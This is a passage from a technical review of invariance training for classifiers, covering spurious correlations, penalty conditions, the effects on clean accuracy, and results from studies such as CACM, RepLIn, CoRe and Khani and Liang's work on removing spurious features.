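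In Waterbirds, the label determines which bird appears in the picture. Birds and backgrounds are correlated in the dataset only because both are correlated with the label. Among images with the same label, the bird's appearance is independent of the background. A classifier that is invariant to the background uses only the bird, so its output must also be independent of the background given the label.

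The situation is different when the content of the image determines the label. On a hypothetical website, a photograph becomes "popular" if it is sharp or if the editors feature it, and every featured photograph gets a red border. Half the photographs are sharp and half are featured, independently of each other. The border does not affect popularity, so a classifier that ignores it has to rely on sharpness. Over the whole site, sharp photographs are equally common with and without a border. Among popular photographs, however, half of those with a border are sharp, compared with all of those without one, because an unfeatured photograph must be sharp to become popular. A penalty within each class would therefore penalise the invariant classifier, so the penalty should compare photographs with and without a border across the whole site.

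In this example, the editors' choice is a common cause of the border and the popularity. If the correlation came instead from how someone selected photographs for the dataset, comparing within each class would again be right, provided the correlation is purely spurious. An engineer therefore has to know how the data came about, and usually can't determine this from the images and labels alone.

Veitch and colleagues tested their theory on text. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in product reviews so that the spelling was correlated with the review score. Writers choose their words to explain a score, so the label determines the text, as in Waterbirds. When the penalty was applied within each class, as few as 1.4% of predictions changed when the spelling changed, compared with at least 2.8% when it was applied across all reviews. In another experiment of this type, on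 natural reviews, applying the penalty across all reviews made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

### The wrong condition in image experiments

In Kaur and colleagues' method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), the user states how each attribute came to be correlated with the label. The method derives the conditions that follow and penalises violations of them with MMD.

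One test used small NORB, a collection of images of toys in five categories. Lighting agreed with the category 90% of the time in one training environment and 95% in the other, but was unrelated to it in the test images. The researchers compared the features under different lighting in four ways:

| Images compared | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 65.5% |
| All images | 72.7% |
| Images from the same environment | 76.2% |
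| Images of the same category | 79.7% |
| Images of the same category and environment | 85.4% |

The environment matters because each one contained different toys, so comparing across environments mixes differences between toys with differences in lighting. In a similar test on coloured digits, where both environments drew on the same digits, accounting for the environment raised accuracy only from 69.7% to 70.4%.

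Every penalty in the table did better than none, so an engineer who tried only a wrong one might be satisfied with it. The harm became obvious as the penalty strength λ rose from 1 to 100. Accuracy fell below 40% with the comparison within environments but across categories, and hardly changed with the correct condition. This is what we would expect from the Waterbirds calculation, because lighting is correlated with the category, and the network can fully equalise its features across lighting only by discarding information about the category.

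Comparing within each class can also be the wrong choice. In artificial data where a common cause linked the attribute and the label, comparing across all classes worked better. Kaur and colleagues also prove that no single condition is right for every kind of dataset, which may explain why the same method does well on one benchmark and badly on another.

Their comparisons with other methods are less conclusive. On coloured digits, where mislabelled images limit accuracy to 75%, CACM scored 70.4% and IRM 50.0%. But CACM received the colour of each digit, while the other methods received only the environment it came from. On Waterbirds, every method had the background labels, and CACM's worst-group accuracy was 84.5%, against 78.5% for adversarial training, the next best. Group DRO scored only 70.4%, far below the 91.0% in Wang and Lu's experiments, so part of CACM's lead may come from the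 training set-up.

### Equal statistics, different answers

Even the right condition doesn't guarantee invariance. Take rooms with a red or blue floor and a small or large object, with all four combinations equally common. A network gives the following output, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) of floor colour and object size:

| Floor | Object | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Small | 0 |
| Red | Large | 1 |
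| Blue | Small | 1 |
| Blue | Large | 0 |

Repainting the floor changes the output in every room, yet the output is statistically independent of floor colour, because it is 1 for half the rooms with red floors and half the rooms with blue ones. If the shapes are spread evenly over the four combinations, the output is also independent of floor colour given the shape.

This network would be useless for naming shapes, so the classification loss would rule it out. A more plausible classifier might name the shape correctly in every bright image but, in the 10% of images that are dark, only for small objects on red floors and large objects on blue floors. If there are two equally common shapes and all the attributes vary independently, its accuracy would be 95% for each shape on each floor. Worst-group accuracy would therefore be 95%, and a penalty on the predicted classes would be zero under either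 condition. The flip rate would still be 10%, because repainting the floor changes the answer in every dark image.

Comparing small objects only with other small objects would reveal the problem, but researchers would first have to suspect that size was involved. Holding every other attribute fixed as well would mean comparing images that differ only in floor colour, which are matched pairs.

Veitch and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary but not sufficient, because the conditions concern distributions while invariance concerns individual inputs. They add that the conditions can also miss a dependence on attribute values that never appear in training, or on an attribute that shares an unrecorded cause with the rest of the image. Measuring the flip rate on even a small set of matched pairs is therefore a useful check on a network trained with these penalties.

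### Penalties based on an estimated effect

All of these methods except PGI need someone to name the irrelevant attribute or divide the data into suitable groups. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, try to estimate from the data how much each attribute matters. Their method, AutoACER, first estimates the causal effect T(a) of attribute a on the label, which is the average change in the label's probability when one switches the attribute on. It then trains the network to respond to the attribute by the same amount:

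penalty = Σ over attributes a of average [f(x) − f(x′) − T(a)]²

Here x is an input with the attribute and x′ is the same input without it. If the attribute is irrelevant and its effect is correctly estimated as zero, this penalty is the same as the paired penalty on the squared change in output.

The full method therefore still needs changed copies of its inputs, but a simpler version for linear classifiers does not. It penalises the weights on each attribute's features in proportion to 1/|T(a)|, where T(a) is the attribute's estimated effect. Estimated effects of 0.5 for shape and 0.1 for floor colour would therefore give penalty strengths of 2 and 10. For one relevant and one irrelevant attribute with separate features, Kumar and colleagues prove that the best classifier does not use the irrelevant attribute as long as its estimated effect is the smaller of the two, even if the estimates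 are inaccurate.

They go wrong when the shortcut is strong. The table shows the estimated effect of an attribute whose true effect is zero, using the better of two estimators in each case. In the first dataset, the irrelevant attribute is the rotation of a handwritten digit. The second dataset consists of artificial sentences in which a hidden common cause links the irrelevant attribute to the label.

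| Strength of the correlation | Rotated digits | Sentences with a hidden cause |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (none) | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 0.27 | 0.67 |

The full penalty uses the estimate as its target, including any such error. If the estimate is 0.27, the penalty is lowest when the network's output changes by 0.27 as the digit is rotated. AutoACER's networks still changed their probabilities less than those of the other methods when the attribute changed, both on these datasets and on a set of real tweets. This may be because even a wrong target can be smaller than the change a network would learn without a penalty. On the digits, AutoACER's average accuracy across the groups was about the same as that of most other methods.

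A relevant attribute can also have an average effect of zero. In You's task where the wall reverses the meaning of the object's colour, switching the colour raises the probability of a label on one kind of wall and lowers it by the same amount on the other. If both walls are equally common, these effects cancel, and AutoACER would train the network to ignore a colour it needs. Kumar and colleagues also note that the method has no guarantee when the label determines the image, as it does in Waterbirds.

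### Why correlation-breaking examples are needed

Estimates of an attribute's effect get worse as the correlation approaches 100% because fewer examples show the attribute without its usual label. The other methods depend on the same examples. If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, a penalty within each class has no backgrounds to compare, because each class appears on only one. Penalties across classes and Group DRO fail too, as CORAL and Group DRO did when Roder and Schweighofer removed the correlation-breaking images from Waterbirds. IRM can't help either, because the background implies the same label in every environment. A rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background give identical answers on every training image, so no statistic computed from those answers and the labels can distinguish the two rules.

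A few such examples may not be enough, because training programs usually compute the penalty on small batches of images. A random batch of 128 from the Waterbirds training set contains 1.5 waterbirds on land on average, and about 22% of batches contain none, which makes any comparison of distributions very noisy. Drawing equal numbers from each group balances each batch, but the network then trains on the same 56 images of waterbirds on land repeatedly.

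The kind of example matters as well as the number. Ahmed and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in 80% of training images and tried two ways of colouring the rest. When the rest took colours that belonged to other digits, ordinary training reached 97.6% accuracy on digits in each other's colours. When they took entirely new colours, it reached only 38.7%. If sevens are usually red, adding purple sevens still leaves every red digit a seven, so the classifier can keep relying on red to identify sevens. Adding red fours makes that rule fail. PGI's 98.5% on coloured digits came from the version with new colours, so its penalty was effective with examples that helped ordinary training little.

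When the training data lack examples that break the correlation, one can create some by intervening. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, studied training sets in which most examples follow the usual correlation and a few come from an intervention that sets one attribute at random. For shapes and floors, the interventional examples would be rooms whose floor colour was chosen at random, and they would not need to come in matched pairs.

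Their method, RepLIn, learns one set of features for each attribute, such as shape and floor colour, and adds two terms to the loss. One penalises statistical dependence between the two sets of features, but only on the interventional examples, because shape and floor colour are correlated in the rest. The other keeps each set informative about its own attribute, since features that contained no information would also be independent.

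The main test used artificial points in a plane, arranged like the blades of a windmill. The network had to identify which blade a point belonged to. In ordinary examples, the blade always agreed with the point's distance from the centre. The table gives accuracy on new points with random distances, for different shares of interventional examples in training. "Balanced" means that ordinary and interventional examples had equal weight in training.

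| Method | 50% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.9% | 62.8% | 59.5% | 60.2% |
| Ordinary training, balanced | 73.7% | 73.6% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 80.1% | 80.4% | 77.4% | 71.9% |
| RepLIn | 87.9% | 83.2% | 73.6% | 67.5% |
| RepLIn, balanced | 88.5% | 87.9% | 86.4% | 78.4% |

Balanced RepLIn did best throughout, but it lost 8 points between 5% and 1%. On face photographs, where the researchers made smiling and gender agree, it also reduced the relative loss of accuracy on interventional images by 4–7% compared with balanced ordinary training.

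The theory behind RepLIn explains why the amount of interventional data matters. In a linear model, the dependence penalty is zero if each set of features encodes its own attribute, but also if the two are swapped, so that the "shape" features encode only the floor. Only the prediction loss distinguishes these solutions, and with few interventional examples the floor predicts the shape almost as well as the shape itself does. If all the coefficients and variances in the model equal 1, Sreekumar and Boddeti's result guarantees the right solution when at least a third of the training data are interventional. The windmill results show that much smaller shares can still help.

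In a harder test with five linked attributes, the advantage disappeared sooner. When half the training data were interventional, balanced RepLIn predicted one of the attributes with 95.4% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for balanced ordinary training. With 10% interventional data, the figures were 72.2% and 74.0%. RepLIn also requires knowing which examples are interventional, which attribute the intervention changed and which other attributes normally influence it. A team that renders its own scenes will have this information, but a collection of photographs from the web rarely includes it.

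## What invariance does to clean accuracy

Invariance training stops a classifier from using an attribute that may have helped it on the training data. This often lowers clean accuracy, but sometimes leaves it unchanged or raises it. The effect depends mainly on how well the classifier can do the task from the relevant attributes alone.

### Giving up a useful shortcut

In the wall-and-shape example, a classifier that relies on the wall gets 95% accuracy on clean images and 5% after the correlation reverses, while one that relies on the shape gets 90% in both cases. Invariance to the wall therefore lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points on clean images and raises it by 85 after the reversal.

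Most changes are less drastic than a full reversal. If the wall agrees with the label in a share r of images, a classifier that follows the wall has accuracy r, so an invariant classifier is more accurate when r is below 90%. This happens when more than one image in 18 comes from the reversed conditions and the rest resemble the training data.

Using both attributes doesn't improve accuracy here. When they disagree, the wall is more likely to be right, so the best classifier always follows it. If shape were right 96% of the time, the best classifier would always follow shape. Ignoring the wall then wouldn't reduce accuracy, but it would raise the ordinary loss from 0.073 to 0.168, because a classifier that sees both attributes can be more confident when they agree. The wall adds information unless shape is always right.

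AutoBackSwap's higher overall accuracy on Waterbirds doesn't count as a gain in clean accuracy, because the test set lacks the training correlation.

### How often the correlation must reverse

The same calculation works for Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's CoRe experiments. The last column gives the share of reversed images at which networks trained with and without the penalty make the same number of errors.

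| Task (irrelevant attribute) | Clean error added (points) | Reversed error removed (points) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman (glasses) | 3.9 | 14.5 | 21% |
| The same, with pretrained image features | 0.3 | 8.6 | 4% |
| Glasses or no glasses (image quality) | 11 | 37 | 23% |
| Adult or child stick figure (movement) | 1 | 32 | 3% |
| Horse or elephant (colour) | 6 | 22 | 21% |

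The penalty is worth using for the stick figures. For three of the other tasks, it would be worth using only if more than a fifth of the images came from reversed conditions.

The penalised classifier had a clean error of about 5.9% with or without pretrained features. The penalty added less error with pretrained features only because the classifier without a penalty did worse on clean images when it used them, at 5.5% instead of 2.0%. The smaller increase therefore doesn't show that pretrained features reduce the loss of accuracy from training for invariance.

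The choice of grouped photographs also affects how much the penalty reduces clean accuracy. When all of them showed men, the penalty raised the clean error on the gender task from 1.9% to 10.1%, and the break-even share was 37% instead of 21%.

### When invariance is free or helps

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen built an artificial case in which invariance barely reduces accuracy. The class of each point depends on its distance from the centre of a plane, while its angle is irrelevant but correlated with the class in training. They tried penalty strengths of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 1. All four did well on the training data, but only a strength of 1 gave almost no errors after the angles changed. Without a penalty, the error after the change was about 58%. Distance separates the classes completely, so the network can ignore the angle without losing accuracy.

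Classifying shape in 3D Shapes should be similar, since every shape appears with every floor colour and the object is always in full view. You's floor-colour experiment can't confirm this, however, because its intended comparison excluded any models that lost clean accuracy. Testing whether invariance lowers clean accuracy would require the clean accuracy of every trained model, including those that failed.

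Invariance can improve clean accuracy when training images are scarce, as it did in the small glasses datasets. In a small training set, irrelevant attributes can easily match the labels by chance. Suppose the set shows ten people, each always with or always without glasses. An attribute that takes one of two values at random for each person has a 1 in 512 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, so among 1,000 independent attributes, about two would do so. Those matches would not hold for new people, so a network that ignored them would do better even under unchanged test conditions.

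In the first of the glasses datasets, CoRe reduced the error on new people from 18.1% to 15.1%, and the improvement held over a wide range of penalty strengths. Both networks fitted every training image, so they did not differ in training accuracy. In the rotated-digit experiment, the penalty also improved accuracy on ordinary upright digits when the team started from 1,000 images. The team reports no such benefit with 10,000, as one would expect if accidental matches were the cause.

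### Choosing the penalty strength

A stronger penalty doesn't necessarily lower clean accuracy gradually. The table continues the worked example with the squared paired penalty:

| λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after reversal | Clean loss | Loss after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 0.14 | 1.95 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.16 | 1.25 |
| 0.06 | 90% | 90% | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 0.32 | 0.42 |

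The loss here is the squared error without the penalty. As the penalty strength rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the weight on shape first exceeds the weight on the wall, and clean accuracy drops abruptly while clean loss hardly changes. From 0.06 to 1, clean accuracy stays the same, clean loss almost doubles, and the loss after reversal falls by nearly two-thirds.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest choosing the largest penalty before the validation loss "increases considerably". They accept that deciding how much accuracy to give up for protection is subjective. In the example, the rule would probably allow λ = 0.06. An engineer who refused to lose any validation accuracy would stop at 0.05, and the classifier would still fail completely after reversal. A small set of reversed images or matched pairs would reveal the difference in robustness between the two settings, but ordinary validation images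 can't.

### Constant outputs and faulty pairs

In the worked example, shape never changes within a pair, so a very large λ does no further harm. As λ grows, the weight on shape approaches 0.8 and the weight on the wall approaches zero. Real pairs are less reliable because a generator used to repaint a wall might also turn a cube into a ball. The penalty would then reduce the classifier's use of shape.

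Suppose this happens in one pair in ten. The weight on shape is then 0.52 at λ = 1, 0.15 at λ = 10 and 0.02 at λ = 100. The weight on the wall also goes to zero, so the output becomes almost constant. Accuracy doesn't fall in this simple case because the two classes are equally common and only the sign of the score matters. If 70% of the objects were cubes, the classifier would also learn a constant term in favour of "cube". That term is the same for both images in a pair, so the penalty doesn't reduce it. A strong enough penalty would make the classifier predict "cube" every time, reducing its accuracy to 70%.

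A lower λ limits this damage but leaves more of the wall's influence in place. Checking whether people still assign the same label to both images in a pair addresses the cause. Even with accurate pairs, a network can reach a nearly constant output if λ is so large that the classification loss has little effect on training.

### Accuracy and invariance on traffic signs and faces

Paul and Burlina (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptation to Hidden Factors of Variation*, measured both clean accuracy and robustness to changes in attributes that nobody had named in advance. They trained an image generator with ten adjustable settings, along with a second network that had to recover each setting from the generated image, so that every setting had a visible effect. One setting controlled the size of a traffic sign, and others controlled lighting or skin colour.

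The classifiers were ResNet-50s. One recognised 43 kinds of German traffic sign, and the other predicted the age of people in photographs. To measure sensitivity to a setting, the team generated images over its whole range, divided the range into ten parts and calculated the accuracy in each:

accuracy gap = highest accuracy among the ten parts − lowest accuracy among them

The table compares three ways to reduce the accuracy gap: augmentation with generated images whose setting is chosen at random, adversarial training within each class, and a KL consistency penalty on pairs of generated images. Each cell gives accuracy on the original test photographs, followed by the gap in points.

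| Setting | No change | Augmentation | Adversarial | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs: size | 98.5% / 22.9 | 98.5% / 4.1 | 98.0% / 10.8 | 96.3% / 34.9 |
| Signs: lighting | 98.5% / 18.5 | 99.1% / 2.8 | 98.0% / 4.5 | 96.0% / 15.7 |
| Faces: lighting | 81.3% / 8.8 | 79.5% / 1.0 | 74.1% / 1.4 | 80.4% / 7.9 |
| Faces: skin colour | 81.3% / 7.2 | 82.5% / 1.1 | 80.1% / 4.0 | 81.5% / 2.1 |

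On the signs, augmentation left accuracy unchanged in one of the ten settings and raised it slightly in the other nine. On faces, the only apparent rise is the 82.5% for skin colour, which is probably a misprint. Paul and Burlina's combined scores for that model imply an accuracy of 78.9%, and they write that the consistency penalty was more accurate. With that correction, augmentation lowered accuracy on faces by 1.5 to 2.8 points in every setting.

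The gaps also overstate the benefit of augmentation, because the test images come from the same generator as the added training images. Augmentation raised the lowest accuracy on generated images from about 82% to at least 95% even for the seven sign settings to which the original classifier was hardly sensitive, so the classifier had evidently become better at recognising generated images in general. When Paul and Burlina tested on photographs sorted by measured brightness, only the consistency penalty reduced the gap for faces, and no method was best on every measure for signs.

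The accuracy gap can also be small for a useless classifier, since one that always gives the same answer does equally badly everywhere. Adversarial training produced something close to this for the sign setting that had mattered least. Accuracy dropped from 98.5% to 21.4%, with a gap of only 1.1 points. The original gap was 0.7 points, so there was very little to reduce.

To take accuracy into account, Paul and Burlina combine the two results in a score called compound accuracy improvement (CAI):

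CAI = v × (reduction in accuracy gap) + (1 − v) × (change in accuracy)

The paper writes the weight v as λ, but this λ is unrelated to the penalty strength. At v = 0.5, removing one point of gap counts as much as one point of accuracy, and at v = 0.75 it counts as much as three. Adversarial training for lighting on faces lost 7.2 points of accuracy and removed 7.4 points of gap, so it scores only 0.1 at v = 0.5 but 3.8 at v = 0.75. The score makes this weighting explicit, but whoever uses the classifier still has to choose v. The break-even share is easier to interpret if they can estimate how often conditions will change.

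### Attributes that matter for some images

An invariance penalty can also remove information that the task requires. In one of You's 3D Shapes tasks, the label is the exclusive-or of the object's colour group and its shape, each of which has two possible values. If all four combinations are equally common, a classifier that uses both attributes can score 100%, but ignoring either one limits it to 50%. An engineer who looked only at each attribute's correlation with the label might call both irrelevant, because neither alone predicts the label better than chance.

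Colour is also only partly relevant in this task. Changing a hue to another in the same group keeps the label, while changing it to one in the other group reverses the label. Penalising differences within a group is harmless, but penalising differences between groups prevents the model from learning the task. Similarly, in You's context-gate task, object colour matters on only one of the two kinds of wall. The safe rule is to penalise only pairs whose correct label stays the same, which requires checking the pairs and not just the attribute's name.

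The same problem arises with ordinary classes. A dataset might have ten equally common classes, two of which are flowers that differ only in colour. If making a classifier ignore colour lowers its accuracy on those two from 90% to 50% but raises it on the other eight from 80% to 92%, average accuracy rises from 82% to 83.6%, even though the classifier can no longer tell the two flowers apart.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun found harm of this kind in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022). They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and used it on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things. Adding random cropping to the ImageNet training reduced accuracy on one iNaturalist class from 70% to 30%. Because this is a single class from a very large collection, it indicates how bad the harm can be but not how common it is.

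When augmentation lowers a class's accuracy, some of the loss may come from restricting the network in general rather than from changing an attribute the class depends on. Balestriero and colleagues also found that some classes lost accuracy under weight decay, which penalises large weights and is unrelated to any visible attribute. To show that invariance to colour caused a loss, for example, one would need to compare colour augmentation with another restriction of similar strength.

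Later work supports the basic finding. *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) reports that the augmentation with the best average accuracy on ImageNet can reduce accuracy on individual classes by up to 20%. With 1,000 classes, a 20-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.02 points, so it is easy to miss. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines class-level effects in methods that blend training images, and looks for the augmentation with the least class bias.

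*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) proposes a training method based on a two-player game, and reports that on five datasets the method limits how much augmentation widens the range of accuracies across classes. The range is an incomplete measure because it also narrows if the best class gets worse. Accuracy for each class, with and without augmentation, would show whether the weak classes had improved.

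### Can removing a useless feature still hurt?

In the cases so far, invariance has lowered accuracy because the relevant attributes were imperfect predictors of the label, training damaged them, or the supposedly irrelevant attribute mattered after all. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, argue that accuracy can fall even without these problems if the training set is too small to determine all the weights. In their model, the relevant features determine the label exactly, and the irrelevant feature adds no information.

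Their simplest example has two relevant features, z₁ and z₂, and one irrelevant feature, s:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + αz₂

Here y is the value to predict and α is a fixed number. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2, so it contains no information about z₂. Many sets of weights fit it, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares.

Without the irrelevant feature s, the solution is 2z₁, which gives z₂ no weight. With s, dividing the weight between z₁ and s gives a smaller norm, so the solution becomes z₁ + s. Substituting the formula for s gives 2z₁ + αz₂. On a new example with z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1, the correct answer is 2. The model without s predicts 0, and the model with s predicts α. Using s therefore gives exactly the right answer if α is 2, but doubles the error if α is −2.

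The general result has the same form:

effective weights with s = weights without s + w × (unseen part of β)

In this formula, w is the weight on s, β describes how s depends on the relevant features, and the unseen part consists of the directions in which the training examples don't vary. Removing s lowers accuracy when β happens to be a good guide to the true weights in those directions. Removing it can therefore raise accuracy on one group of test examples and lower it on another.

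Khani and Liang prove that removing s can increase the error even when the data are balanced so that s and the label are independent in both the training and test sets. Under a worst-case change to s, however, the model without s always does better. Their argument is therefore about lost accuracy on unchanged data and doesn't imply that relying on the shortcut is robust.

The experiments used three datasets, with small training sets of 500 or 1,000 labelled examples. In Double-MNIST, each picture shows two digits, and the task is to name the left one. The right digit has the same label as the left 90% of the time, and the irrelevant feature is the right digit's label, supplied as a separate input. In the second dataset, the task is to say whether a celebrity is wearing lipstick, and the irrelevant feature is whether they are wearing earrings. The third consists of comments to classify as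 toxic or not, with words such as "gay" or "black" as the irrelevant feature. Worst-case accuracy counts an example as correct only if the model is right for every value of the irrelevant feature.

| Model | Double-MNIST | Lipstick | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 92.7% | 83.5% | 90.1% |
| With the feature, worst case | 47.3% | 66.7% | 74.9% |
| Without the feature | 92.1% | 82.5% | 89.0% |
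| Without it, after self-training | 92.7% | 83.2% | 89.6% |

Removing the feature lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points and raised worst-case accuracy by at least 14 points. Accuracy changed far more for some groups than it did on average. It rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings but no lipstick, and fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both.

These experiments confirm that removal can reduce accuracy, but they don't separate the cause proposed in the theory from other possible causes. A small network trained on 1,000 pictures doesn't classify the left digit perfectly, so a second label that agrees 90% of the time helps in the same way as the wall colour in the worked example. The gap between the two Double-MNIST models shrank with more training data, which fits either explanation.

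Deleting an input also doesn't make a network invariant to what a picture shows. The models without the extra feature still received both digits, or the whole photograph including the earrings. On Double-MNIST, the model without the extra label scored 94.8% when the digits matched and 64.1% when they didn't, so it was probably still using the right-hand digit. Its worst-case accuracy covers only changes to the deleted label, and full invariance to the right-hand digit could reduce clean accuracy by more than 0.6 points or by less.

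Self-training recovers much of the lost accuracy by using unlabelled examples. A model that uses the irrelevant feature, s, labels these examples, and a second model without access to s is trained on those labels. In the linear theory, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first on unchanged data, but its predictions stay the same when s is changed.

That also means it can repeat the first model's mistakes. On Double-MNIST, self-training restored overall accuracy to 92.7%, but accuracy on pictures with two different digits fell from 64.1% to 56.7%. On the lipstick task, accuracy for the weakest group hardly changed, at 58.7% compared with 59.1%.
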